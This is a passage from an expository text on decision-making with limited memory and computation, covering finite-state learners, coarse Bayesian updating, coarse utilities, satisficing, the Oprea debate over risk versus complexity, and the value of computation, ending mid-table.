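The five-level agent is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them in response to its input. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out how well such a machine can learn which of two hypotheses is true. Their learner has m memory states and receives an endless series of independent signals. Its next state depends only on its current state and the latest signal, and its guess depends only on its current state.

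Hellman and Cover derived the lowest error rate that any such learner can approach in the long run. If the hypotheses start out equally likely, and each signal favours one of them or the other by the same likelihood ratio λ, their formula reduces to

lowest error rate = 1 / (1 + λ^(m−1)).

With signals of strength 1.2, a learner with five states can be right about 67 per cent of the time. A learner needs 18 states to get the error rate below 5 per cent. An exact Bayesian would eventually be right almost all the time.

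A learner with five states in a row illustrates where the formula comes from. A signal for rain moves the learner up one state, and a signal for dry weather moves it down one. If it is going to rain, signals for rain are 1.2 times as common as signals for dry weather, so in the long run the learner spends 1.2 times as long in each state as in the one below. It guesses rain in the top two states and dry in the bottom two, and tosses a coin in the middle. Its guesses are right 61 per cent of the time.

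The learner could do better if it made more of its guesses at the ends of the row, where its evidence is strongest. If it never leaves an end once it gets there, then starting from the middle it reaches the correct end first only 59 per cent of the time, and it can't recover from a mistake. But if it leaves an end with a tiny probability when a contrary signal arrives, it is nearly always at an end, and it spends 1.2^4 ≈ 2.07 times as long at the correct one as at the wrong one, which gives the 67 per cent in the formula. Lowering the probability of leaving always helps slightly as long as it stays above zero, so no rule of this kind is the best.

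The tiny probability requires a random device. Hellman and Cover (1971) showed in *On Memory Saved by Randomization* that for any number of states there are problems in which every deterministic rule does hardly better than guessing, while a two-state randomized rule is almost always right. But Hellman (1972) showed in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* that for any given problem a fixed number of extra bits makes up for the lack of randomness, however large the memory, so randomness matters most when memory is very small.

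### Wilson's agent and polarisation

In Wilson's (2003) *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, the learner must eventually act. Before each signal there is a small chance η that the signals stop and the learner has to choose between two actions, one correct if the state of the world is H and the other if it is L. The learner has N memory states. Wilson characterises the rule that maximises its chance of choosing correctly when η is close to zero, so that the learner expects a long series of signals.

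Under this rule the agent moves one state up or down with each signal until it reaches an end state, which it leaves only with a small probability. That probability shrinks towards zero as η does, but more slowly, so the agent usually has time to leave a wrong end state before it must act. Its success rate approaches the maximum given by Hellman and Cover's formula. If signals vary in strength, the agent ignores all but the strongest signal for H and the strongest for L. Wilson also proves that an agent that reconsiders the rule partway through, knowing only its current memory state, has no reason to depart from it.

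In each memory state, the agent's credence in H should be the probability of H given that state. In state i, this is the credence of someone who remembers i − 1 signals for H and N − i signals for L. With five states and signals of strength 1.2, the levels are about 0.33, 0.41, 0.5, 0.59 and 0.67. They are much closer together than 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 because five states cannot preserve enough weak evidence to justify a credence of 0.75. Where the levels should be placed therefore depends on the strength of the evidence as well as on the decisions the agent faces.

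Wilson uses the model to explain belief polarisation, in which people with opposing views become more confident in them after seeing the same evidence. Two agents might each have four memory states, from state 1 (most confident of L) to state 4 (most confident of H). Both receive a signal for L followed by two for H. An agent that starts in state 2 drops to state 1 and probably stays there. An agent that starts in state 3 goes down to 2 and then up to 4. An exact Bayesian would have moved slightly towards H from either starting point.

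Wilson's real example is a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment saw the same studies of its effect on crime and both groups became more convinced of their original views. The match is suggestive, but the model also predicts that polarisation depends on the order of the evidence. If the two signals for H come first, both agents will probably finish in state 4. An experiment that shuffled the studies would therefore test the memory explanation much better than the original result does.

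### Repeated decisions in a changing world

Wilson's agent decides once about a fact that never changes, whereas an investor must decide repeatedly while the market changes. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe an automaton for problems like the investor's. The world is either good or bad and switches with a small probability in each round. The safe action always has a payoff of zero, while the risky one gains in a good world and loses in a bad one. The agent never sees its payoffs and receives signals only when it takes the risky action, so its choices affect what it learns. This is also true in Cover and Hellman's (1970) *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory*.

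Halpern and colleagues' automaton has states numbered from 0 upwards. In state 0 it plays safe, but in each round it moves to state 1 with a small probability, to find out whether the world has improved. In every other state it takes the risk. Strong good signals move it up, strong bad signals move it down, and it ignores weaker signals. It has to leave its end states more readily than Wilson's automaton does, because an agent that hardly ever left the top state would keep taking risks long after the world had turned bad.

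In one of their simulations, the world switches with probability 0.001 per round and the risky action wins or loses 1. An agent that always knew the state of the world would earn 0.5 per round on average, because the world is good half the time. The automaton earns more than 0.4 with five states and more than 0.15 with two. Halpern and colleagues did not find the best automaton of each size, as Wilson did for the simpler problem. They proved instead that theirs comes arbitrarily close to the ideal as the number of states grows, provided the world changes rarely enough and the agent checks for improvement much more often than the world changes. (They also obtain polarisation by charging the agent for each signal it reads, which limits computation instead of memory.)

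### Coarse Bayesian updating

The automaton models derive the agent's beliefs from a limit on memory. *Coarse Bayesian Updating* (Jakobsen, 2025) starts from the beliefs and leaves open why they are coarse. A Coarse Bayesian agent divides all probability distributions over the states of the world into cells. Each cell is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two distributions in it, and one distribution in each cell is its representative. The agent's initial belief is one of these representatives. When a signal arrives, the agent works out which cell contains the exact Bayesian answer and adopts that cell's representative.

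Jakobsen proves that an agent updates in this way if and only if it satisfies three axioms.

1. Homogeneity: signals with the same likelihood ratios lead to the same belief.
2. Cognizance: if either of two signals would lead to a certain belief, then learning only that one of the two has arrived also leads to that belief.
3. Confirmation: if a signal exactly supports one of the beliefs that the agent can hold, the agent adopts it.

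Cognizance makes the cells convex. For an exact Bayesian, the belief after learning "one signal or the other" is a weighted average of the beliefs after each signal, so a cell that contains two points must contain the points between them. An exact Bayesian satisfies all three axioms and their converses. Under mild conditions, adding the converse of any one axiom makes a Coarse Bayesian exact. The converse of homogeneity, for example, requires signals with different likelihood ratios to lead to different beliefs, so no cell can contain more than one point.

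In this model, the same agent can both underreact and overreact. The five-level agent ignores a single signal of strength 1.2, but three such signals received together raise its belief to 0.63, which it stores as 0.75. Homogeneity, however, rules out any effect of framing on beliefs.

Finer cells don't always help. In an example from Jakobsen, two agents start with a credence of 0.8 in a state that can stand for rain, and each can win 1 by betting correctly on rain or dry weather. One agent stores every nonzero credence as 0.8. The other uses finer cells, storing credences of 0.75 or more as 0.8 and lower nonzero credences as 1/3. Both then see a forecast that brings the exact credence to 2/3 with probability 0.6 and to 1 with probability 0.4.

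The agent with coarser cells bets on rain regardless and wins 80 per cent of the time. When its exact credence in rain is 2/3, the agent with finer cells stores 1/3 and bets on dry weather, so it wins only 60 per cent of the time overall. Without the forecast, it would also have bet on rain and won 80 per cent of the time, so free, accurate information made it worse off. Jakobsen shows that, under mild conditions, a change of cells is guaranteed never to harm any decision only if each new level represents a single exact belief.

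Jakobsen also explains when the order or grouping of signals matters. Either may affect an agent that rounds its beliefs after every signal, but neither affects one that remembers all its signals and rounds only the final result. Remembering every signal uses up the memory that coarse beliefs might have saved, so this remedy suits an agent that has plenty of room to store evidence but finds exact beliefs hard to work with.

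An agent can also round the signals and update exactly on the results. The order of the signals then makes no difference, but the agent can become certain of something false. Suppose a sensor shows green 80% of the time and red 20% of the time in dry weather, and the reverse before rain. If the agent treats green as uninformative but takes full account of red, the occasional red signals in dry weather will eventually convince it that rain is coming.

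### What a memory of B bits must lose

Engineers study the same limits in partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), where an agent acts repeatedly in a world whose state it cannot see directly. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, prove a lower bound on the loss of any agent with B bits of memory, which can be in at most 2^B memory states. They look for groups of beliefs that call for different actions, so that confusing one group with another causes at least a certain loss. The bound multiplies this minimum loss by how often the agent reaches such beliefs and by the share of uncertainty about the right group that remains after the agent has used its memory and its current observation. The agent does not need to remember anything it can observe when it chooses. Later losses count for less in the bound.

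In one example the bound is exact. An object moves around a ring, and the agent earns 1 in each round in which it guesses the object's position. After the first round, it sees either the position or only how far the object has just moved. An agent with unlimited memory earns a total of 10 if the ring has 16 positions, the agent sees the object's position half the time, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

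| Bits of memory | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 2.25 | 0 |

Here each bit is worth twice as much as the one before, whereas in the bets with unknown prices each bit was worth a quarter as much as the one before. This is because storing 0.62 as 0.6 rarely changes a bet and loses little when it does, but guessing a position next to the right one earns nothing. A designer should therefore find out how the loss grows with the size of an error before deciding how many bits to store.

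Kutay and colleagues also propose a method for choosing which beliefs to store. It takes candidates from simulated runs and scores each set on how close it comes to the exact beliefs, how well it represents the beliefs that result from updating those in the set, and how much worse it makes the agent's actions. Among methods with equal memory, it was best or tied for best on nine of 11 standard test problems and second on the other two. In one problem with four bits of memory, it scored 3.71, against 3.73 for an agent with exact beliefs and 1.48 for the next-best method. In another, it scored 0.60 against 2.08 for the agent with exact beliefs, so choosing beliefs carefully does not always make up for a small memory.

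An agent can also vary the resolution with how far ahead it is planning. *Adaptive Belief Discretization for POMDP Planning* (Grover and Dimitrakakis, 2021) uses a fine grid of beliefs for the next step and coarser grids for later steps, because errors about the distant future count for less. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the grid can be about twice as coarse seven steps ahead.

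### Outright belief and sets of credences

People often say that they believe something without giving a degree. On a common philosophical view, someone believes a proposition outright when her credence in it exceeds a threshold such as 0.95. This view divides credences into three coarse cells, for belief, disbelief and suspended judgement. But people who believe something usually reason as if it were true, which amounts to treating every credence in the top cell as 1. This saves a lot of work, because they can draw conclusions by logic without calculating probabilities.

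Storing only the outright belief also causes trouble when the stakes are high. Someone with a credence of 0.96 that a wild mushroom is safe believes outright that it is. If eating it gains 1 when it is safe and loses 100 when it isn't, the expected result is a loss of about 3. Eating it is worthwhile only if her credence exceeds 0.99. She could suspend her belief when so much is at stake, but if she has stored only the belief, she no longer has the 0.96 to use instead.

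Many small doubts can also add up. In the philosopher Henry Kyburg's 1961 lottery paradox, someone believes that each of 1,000 tickets will lose, since each has a 999 in 1,000 chance of losing. She also believes that one ticket will win, so her beliefs cannot all be true. Representing the top cell by 0.97 would avoid the contradiction, but then she could no longer rely on logic alone, because among 23 independent propositions with a credence of 0.97 each, at least one is more likely than not to be false. Outright belief is a good way to store credences when the stakes are ordinary and the chains of reasoning are short.

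Coarse credences guide choices differently from sets of credences, although a cell is also a set of probabilities. Some philosophers hold that an agent with poor evidence about rain should have a range of credences, say from 0.375 to 0.625, instead of a single number. A coarse agent with that cell acts on the cell's representative, 0.5, so it will pay any price below 5, but none above 5, for a bet that pays 10 if it rains. An agent with the range of credences has no settled answer at prices between 3.75 and 6.25, so it needs a separate rule for choosing.

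The two also respond differently to weak evidence. One signal of strength 1.2 leaves the coarse agent at 0.5 but moves the whole range up, to between 0.42 and 0.67. Storing the new endpoints exactly takes more memory than storing one exact credence. If the agent instead stores only which of the five original cells the range touches, it records 0.5 and 0.75 after one signal, and 0.5, 0.75 and 1 after two. Further signals of the same strength never eliminate 0.5, so although this agent avoids false precision, it learns as little from weak signals as the coarse agent does.

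### Sure losses

Coarse credences can break the laws of probability, and so expose the agent to sure losses, if the agent rounds each credence separately. Suppose exactly one of three horses will win and the evidence favours none of them. The five-level agent rounds its credence in each horse from 1/3 to 0.25. If it trades at prices equal to its credences, it will sell a bet on each horse for 0.25. Each bet pays 1 if its horse wins, so the agent collects 0.75 and pays out 1 whichever horse wins.

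Rounding the whole probability distribution at once solves this problem. Jakobsen's representatives are complete distributions, so a Coarse Bayesian's beliefs obey the laws of probability at every moment. However, distributions in steps of 0.25 cannot treat three horses equally. The closest ones give one horse 0.5 and the others 0.25 each, so the agent has to favour one horse for no reason.

Sure losses from bets made at different times are harder to prevent. Suppose the five-level agent has a credence of 0.5 in rain and knows that it is about to see a forecast that is right 60 per cent of the time. The exact credence will be 0.6 if the forecast is for rain and 0.4 if it is for dry weather, but the agent will store 0.5 in both cases. Before the forecast, it will pay 0.6 for a bet that pays 1 if it rains and is void unless the forecast is for rain. It will also sell, for 0.4, a bet that pays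 1 if it rains and is void unless the forecast is for dry weather. If the forecast is for rain, it will sell back the first bet for 0.5. If the forecast is for dry weather, it will buy back the second bet for 0.5, so it loses 0.1 in both cases.

No finite set of levels prevents such losses for an agent that knows how strong its signals are and never becomes certain. When the agent is at its highest level, another favourable signal should raise its credence, but there is no higher level to move to. A trader who knows this can combine bets as above and add a side bet on the signal, so that the agent loses whatever happens.

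An agent that makes the best use of a small memory can still be open to sure losses. Wilson's agent has five memory states. In the middle state its credence is 0.5, and a signal of strength 1.2 should move it to 0.545 or 0.455. Its credence moves to 0.59 or 0.41 instead, so a trader can gain about 0.045 from the agent whichever signal arrives. Yet no other five-state rule guesses correctly more often in the long run. The trader profits by remembering the agent's previous state, which the agent has forgotten. Such a loss is therefore evidence that the trader has a better memory, not that the agent uses its own badly.

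Average losses are a better way to compare coarse agents. Jakobsen limits the size of bets and measures the most an agent could lose on average to a bettor who knows the exact Bayesian belief. Jakobsen finds that this maximum loss increases with the distance between the agent's belief and the exact one, and likens the bettor's gain to a money pump, though the bettor gains only on average. Wilson's agent is defensible on average performance because it makes the best use of its limited memory, but not every coarse agent does. On signals of strength 1.2, the agent that rounds to the nearest quarter after each signal is right half the time, but it could be right two-thirds of the time if it used the same five memory states better.

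## Storing desires at limited resolution

Utilities take up memory, so an agent that stores its beliefs coarsely will probably have to store its desires coarsely too. For example, an agent might be choosing between flats that are worth exactly 10.0, 10.6 and 11.2 to it. Its designer could make it ignore small differences in value or sort the values into bins, and the two methods lead to different choices.

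### Thresholds and bins

Suppose the agent prefers one flat to another only if the first is worth at least 1 more than the second. It is then indifferent between 10.0 and 10.6, and between 10.6 and 11.2, but it prefers 11.2 to 10.0. R. Duncan Luce called this kind of preference a semiorder in 1956. He imagined 401 cups of coffee, each with slightly more sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but someone who likes one lump of sugar will prefer the first cup, which has one, to the last, which has five.

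Now suppose the agent has bins of width 1, so that every value from 10 up to 11 counts as the same. Indifference is then transitive, because two flats in the same bin as a third are also in the same bin as each other. But the agent ranks some flats that are nearly equal in value and fails to rank others that are further apart.

| Values | Threshold of 1 | Bins of width 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0 and 10.6 | indifferent | indifferent |
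| 10.6 and 11.2 | indifferent | prefers 11.2 |
| 10.0 and 11.2 | prefers 11.2 | prefers 11.2 |
| 10.1 and 10.9 | indifferent | indifferent |
| 10.9 and 11.1 | indifferent | prefers 11.1 |

Bins save memory because the agent needs only three bits to record which of eight bins a flat belongs to, whereas a threshold requires it to keep the exact values to tell whether they differ by 1. A threshold suits an agent that has room for exact values but doesn't trust small differences between them. With a threshold, though, a series of swaps between flats that seem equally good can take the agent from 11.2 down to 10.0, a risk that bins avoid.

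An investigator who lets the agent report indifference can refute bins with three options. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but prefers C to A, no set of bins fits its answers. Refuting a threshold in favour of bins is harder, because any preferences that come from bins could also come from a threshold if the options in each bin were worth exactly the same and the bins lay more than 1 apart. The investigator therefore needs an independent measure of value, such as money.

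With sums of money, she can keep two sums 0.5 apart and move the pair along the scale. An agent with a constant threshold of 1 is indifferent at every position. The agent with bins has a preference at half the positions, those where a boundary falls between the two sums. If she forces a choice, this agent always picks the larger sum at those positions and tosses a coin at the others, whereas an agent with exact values and random errors picks the larger sum at about the same rate everywhere. She must keep each agent's answers separate, because if the agents' boundaries lie in different places, then at any position half of them always pick the larger sum and half toss a coin. The pooled rate is then 75 per cent everywhere, which looks like random error.

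### How many levels, and where to put them

Suppose an agent chooses between two options whose values are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, but it records only which of N equal-width bins each value falls in. The two options share a bin with probability 1/N. When they do, the agent tosses a coin, so it picks the worse option with probability 1/(2N), or 12.5 per cent with four bins.

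These mistakes are small. Two options in the same bin differ by a third of its width on average, so the average loss is 10/(6N²), or about 0.10 with four bins. Doubling the number of bins halves the number of mistakes and quarters the loss. An agent that instead uses a threshold of 2.5, the width of each of the four bins, does worse. It picks the worse option 22 per cent of the time and loses 0.26 on average, because it tosses a coin for every pair closer than 2.5, including pairs that a bin boundary would have separated. Bins work less well when there are many options, since several usually land in the top bin. With ten options and four bins, the average loss is about 0.48.

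Bins of equal width make sense only if all values are equally common. The economist Arthur Robson (2001) asked how evolution would divide values into a limited number of bins for an animal that chooses between pairs of options. The chance that both options land in the same bin is the sum of the squares of the bins' probabilities, which is smallest when every bin is equally likely. The bins should therefore be narrower where values are more common.

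Robson's rule minimises the number of mistakes. Nick Netzer (2009) minimised the average loss instead. Mistakes in wide bins cause larger losses, so the agent should move some levels from the common values to the rare ones. When there are many levels, Robson's rule makes their density proportional to the frequency of the values, and Netzer's makes it proportional to that frequency raised to the power 2/3. If some values are eight times as common as others, Robson's rule gives them eight times as many levels per unit of value, and Netzer's gives them four times as many.

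For example, suppose 80 per cent of options are worth between 0 and 2 and the rest between 2 and 10, with values evenly spread within each range. An agent with five bins does as follows.

| Placement of the five bins | Picks the worse of two options | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal widths | 32.5% | 0.217 |
| Equal frequencies (Robson): four below 2, one above | 10% | 0.067 |
| Close to Netzer's rule: three below 2, two above | 11.7% | 0.037 |

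An agent that uses a small memory well will have unstable preferences, because it adjusts its levels to its surroundings and so values the same option differently when they change. With Robson's bins for this market, it distinguishes 0.4 from 0.6 but treats 3 and 9 as equally good. If it moves to a market where values are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and adjusts its bins, it distinguishes 3 from 9 but not 0.4 from 0.6.

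Levels that work for comparing guaranteed outcomes can mislead an agent about gambles. If the agent numbers Robson's five bins from 1 to 5, an option worth 1.9 is at level 4, while an even chance of 0 or 10 averages level 3. An agent that compares these numbers chooses the option, even though the gamble is worth 5 on average. It can avoid this mistake by also storing the average value of each bin. The option then counts as 1.75 and the gamble as about 3.1, so the agent takes the gamble.

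### Noise in place of levels

The same advice about placement applies to an agent that has a continuous scale but makes random errors when reading it. Suppose that in the market of mostly low values, the agent's internal scale runs from 0 to 1 and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the agent divides each value by 10, it ranks options worth 0.5 and 1.5 in the wrong order about 24 per cent of the time. If it instead places each option according to the share of options worth less, these two sit at 0.2 and 0.6, and the error rate falls to about 0.2 per cent. For options worth 4 and 8, the two error rates are swapped. But the agent meets pairs below 2 sixteen times as often as pairs above 2, so the scale based on shares is better, even though it distorts the values.

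People also seem to distort values and probabilities when they make choices. A group of neuroscientists has argued that these distortions are close to the best an agent can do if noise always corrupts its calculations. In two experiments, they changed which distortion would earn the most, and people adapted each time. This is better evidence than a good fit to old data, because the theory had to predict how behaviour would change.

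### Satisficing

The coarsest scale that can guide a choice has two values, good enough and not good enough. In Simon's satisficing, the boundary between them is the aspiration level. The agent examines options one at a time and stops at the first that reaches it.

An agent that stores values at only two levels chooses poorly between options it already has, since by the formula for equal bins it picks the worse of two options 25 per cent of the time. Two levels work much better when the agent has to search. Suppose values are again spread evenly from 0 to 10, and each inspection subtracts 0.2 from the value the agent ends up with. If the best option so far is worth a, the next has a (10 − a)/10 chance of being better, and if it is better the average gain is (10 − a)/2. The expected gain from inspecting one more option is therefore (10 − a)²/20. This equals 0.2 when a is 8, so the agent should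 accept the first option worth 8 or more.

On average, the agent inspects five options and accepts one worth 9, which leaves 8 after costs. Knowing the exact values would not help it, because it only needs to know whether each option is worth at least 8. An agent that always inspects a fixed number of options and takes the best can net at most about 7.4, which it gets by inspecting six. The agent also does worse if its aspiration level is far too low or too high. With a level of 5 it nets 7.1, and with a level of 9.5 it inspects 20 options on average and nets only 5.75.

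The aspiration level should fall as the options run out. If the agent can't go back to an option it has rejected and must take the last one if it reaches it, it should accept anything worth more than about 6.6 with three options left, 6.0 with two left and 4.8 with one left.

Often the agent doesn't know what values to expect. Simon suggested that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. For example, the agent could raise its level by 0.4 whenever an option is good enough and lower it by 0.1 whenever one isn't. The level then settles near the value that one option in five meets or exceeds, which is 8 if values run from 0 to 10. If the market declines and values run only from 0 to 5, the level drifts down to about 4. The best level there is 3.6, but an agent that uses 4 nets 3.5 per search, only about 0.1 less than the maximum.

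Simon also allowed a separate aspiration level for each attribute, so that a flat must be both cheap enough and near enough. The agent then never has to weigh rent against distance, but it rejects a flat that is slightly too far away even if the rent is almost nothing.

### Utility attached to descriptions

Bins can also be descriptions of the world rather than ranges of numbers. In *Language-based Games*, Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass start with a language, which is a set of statements that may be true or false. A situation is a set of statements that can all be true together and to which no other statement in the language can be added without contradiction. They assign a utility to each situation, so an agent can prefer one state of the world to another only if it can describe the difference in its language. If the language has a separate statement for every outcome, the theory reduces to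 ordinary game theory.

In one of their examples, Alice is shopping for a suitcase and a car. Her language for suitcases has one description for prices from $290 to just under $300 and another for prices from $300 to just under $310. She cares about the difference between $299 and $300 but not between $300 and $301, so a shrewd retailer charges $299. Her language for cars describes prices in steps of $500. She might drive across town to save $50 on a $300 suitcase, but she can't prefer a car at $20,000 to the same car at $20,050. This fits Netzer's rule if Alice rarely buys anything that expensive.

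Alice can tell these prices apart. Bjorndahl and colleagues answer that she has a rich language for describing the world and a coarser one for her preferences. They also suggest that a word such as "cheap" might cover different prices for cars and for restaurant meals. That seems plausible, but an investigator who sets the boundaries of such words after seeing Alice's choices can explain almost anything. The investigator should therefore test the boundaries on choices that weren't used to set them, as with separate rankings for each context.

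Statements in the language can also describe beliefs, which may explain Allais's paradox. In a version with larger prizes, most people choose $1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also choose a 10 per cent chance of $5 million over an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Suppose Alice treats any chance above 0 and up to 5 per cent as 2.5 per cent, any chance above 5 and up to 15 per cent as 10 per cent, and any chance from 85 up to 95 per cent as 90 per cent. If her utilities are −10 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 3 for $5 million, she values the options as follows.

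| Option | Exact probabilities | Alice's coarse probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 89% chance of $1 million, 10% of $5 million, 1% of nothing | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | −8.79 | −8.9 |
| 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing | −8.7 | −8.7 |

With exact probabilities she would choose the riskier option both times. Rounding raises the 1 per cent chance of nothing to 2.5 per cent, which makes her prefer the certain million. Her rounded probabilities for that gamble add up to 1.025, so she has made the same mistake as the agent that rounded its credence in each horse separately. Scaling them down to add up to 1 would not change her choice.

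Rounding could also explain why people buy one lottery ticket but not two. Suppose a $1 ticket has a one in two million chance of winning $1 million, and Alice treats every chance up to 0.01 per cent as 0.005 per cent. She then values one ticket at $50 and expects to gain $49. Two tickets cost $2, but she treats the chance of winning as the same, so she expects to gain only $48. But she would also pay $49 for one ticket, which few people would. Bjorndahl and colleagues admit that most of their boundaries for probabilities look arbitrary, and that Alice might well distinguish 10 from 11 per cent if the choice also involved 10.1 and 10.9 per cent.

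Sharp boundaries cause a different problem when people care what others believe about them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players, Alice and Bob, also hate to defect when the other is certain that they will, the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies in which each player does best given correct beliefs about the other. If Alice is certain to defect, Bob knows it, and she would rather cooperate. If there is any chance that she will cooperate, Bob isn't certain, and she would rather defect. An equilibrium can exist if each player's dislike of defecting grows gradually with the other's confidence. With the payoffs that Bjorndahl and colleagues use, and a utility for defecting that falls in proportion to the other player's confidence, each player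 could defect 36 per cent of the time in equilibrium.

### Is it risk or complexity?

If people choose oddly between gambles because they round or calculate noisily, they should make similar errors when they value something equally complicated but riskless. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this prediction with two of the main findings behind prospect theory. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give unlikely outcomes too much weight.

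The first finding is the fourfold pattern. People tend to value a 10 per cent chance of $25 at more than its average of $2.50, and a 90 per cent chance at less than its average of $22.50. They also tend to pay more than the average loss to avoid an unlikely loss, and less than the average loss to avoid a likely one. The second finding is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains.

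Oprea showed people sets of 100 boxes containing money. In one task, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. As a lottery, the set paid whatever was in one box chosen at random. As a "mirror", it paid the average of all the boxes, so this set paid $22.50. Each person valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors, with the order of the two types randomized, by choosing between the boxes and a list of guaranteed amounts (or, for loss aversion, between nothing and a list of mixed gambles). Any value for a mirror other than its average is a mistake. The main version had 184 participants, and all versions together had 673.

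People made the same errors with mirrors as with lotteries. The fourfold pattern was 97 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion about 80 per cent as strong. People who departed further from the average in the predicted direction for mirrors also did so for lotteries (correlation 0.62). If the patterns were purely a taste about risk, participants would show them in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14 per cent did. Oprea concluded that the patterns come largely from mistakes in valuing complicated things.

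Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and attributed the results to a confusing experiment. According to the abstract in Wu (2025), *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, 75 per cent of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The other 25 per cent mostly valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that 21 per cent of participants, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier experiments, gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance.

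Careless answers can mimic the fourfold pattern. Suppose 80 per cent of people correctly value a mirror worth $2.50, and the rest pick a number between $0 and $25 at random. The mean valuation is then $4.50, and for a mirror worth $22.50 it is $20.50, but the median is correct in both cases. If the same people are careless about lotteries, errors in the two tasks will also be correlated.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects that the median hides most of the valuation errors. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, the mean values of mirrors still differed from the correct ones in the predicted direction in all ten tasks (p < 0.001 in each), and the correlation with lotteries remained. He also argues that the comprehension questions were meant to teach the rules. Participants had to correct each mistake before moving on, and the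 error rate on the questions about mirrors fell by more than half. Only 12 per cent of all comprehension errors were both on the last question and consistent with confusing mirrors with lotteries.

These are good reasons not to exclude everyone who made an error, but they don't rule out carelessness. Oprea points out that about 75 per cent of wrong valuations erred in the direction prospect theory predicts. But if people picked numbers uniformly at random between $0 and $25, over 80 per cent of their answers in the four tasks on gains would err in that direction too.

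In his *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea accepts that near-random answers could produce the fourfold pattern, but counts them among the shortcuts people take when valuation is difficult. The remaining disagreement is whether earlier experiments were as difficult as his. The rates of incoherent answers suggest the earlier experiments were much easier, yet the pattern appeared in them too.

Choices between two options avoid some of this problem, because random answers push the results towards 50:50 without creating a false fourfold pattern. But the evidence from such choices conflicts. Data Colada reports an experiment by Wu in which people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when choosing between lotteries, but not when choosing between mirrors. Oprea's original article cites a follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated lotteries and mirrors almost identically.

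In the largest test, *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They studied aversion to small risks and the common ratio effect, in which people prefer a certain prize to a larger one that is only likely, but switch to the larger one when both chances shrink by the same factor. Both patterns were strong in risky choices. They were much weaker in riskless versions of the same choices once the researchers emphasised that there was no risk or looked only at people who had understood this. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that a similar pattern in riskless choices is not reliable evidence that the risky choices are mistakes. Some of the risky choices could still be mistakes, and the researchers did not study the whole fourfold pattern. They also warn against treating low confidence as a sign of error,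 since people often say they are unsure of a choice when they mean that the gamble might turn out badly.

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless choices can show the same patterns as risky ones but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky called the consequences of their theory normatively unacceptable and based it partly on how people perceive riskless things such as brightness and temperature. Wakker thinks complexity is one cause of probability weighting and loss aversion, so it does not replace them. In his replies, Oprea largely agrees and now claims only that valuation mistakes explain a good part of the patterns prospect theory describes.

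Prospect theory describes people's choices equally well whichever side is right. The dispute matters more to someone who wants to advise a person or act for her. In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Wakker used prospect theory to correct for probability weighting and loss aversion in people's choices and estimate their utilities. This correction gives an adviser a better idea of what the person wants if those patterns are mistakes, but it leaves out part of what she wants if she really does mind losses more than she values equal gains.

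## Deciding how much to compute

Suppose option A is worth 5 and option B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 9, and a calculation would reveal which. An agent that skips the calculation takes A and gets 5, because B is worth only 4.5 on average. If it does the calculation, it takes B when B is worth 9 and A otherwise, so it expects (9 + 5)/2 = 7. The calculation is worth making if the resources it uses are worth less than 2.

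A calculation has value only if it might change what the agent does. If B were worth 0 or 4, the agent would take A whatever the result, so the calculation would be worthless. Unreliable calculations can be worthless for the same reason. If the calculation is right 80 per cent of the time, B is worth 7.2 on average after a favourable result and 1.8 after an unfavourable one. The agent then expects 6.1 instead of 5, so it should give up at most 1.1 to calculate. If the calculation is right only 55 per cent of the time, B is worth 4.95 even after a favourable result, and the agent should take A without calculating.

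### Deciding how long to think

To value a calculation, an agent must work out what it might reveal and how likely each result is. That takes thought too, and the agent could ask whether this extra thought is worth the effort, and so on without end. This regress may be the paradox that Savage suspected would arise if the theory included the effort of thinking.

One way to stop the regress is to make a rough estimate of the value of thinking, without asking whether the estimate was worth making. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013, dating from 1987) divides the value of a computation into two parts. The object-related value is the gain from knowing more about the problem. The inference-related value covers the drawbacks of the reasoning itself, such as the delay it causes or a doctor's difficulty in following it. The agent should choose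 the way of reasoning with the best balance of the two.

Horvitz worked with doctors in intensive care and in tissue pathology, where delays have very different costs. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Method | Minutes | Value of the treatment chosen | Net value if a minute costs 0.2 | Net value if a minute costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Quick rule | 1 | 85 | 84.8 | 83 |
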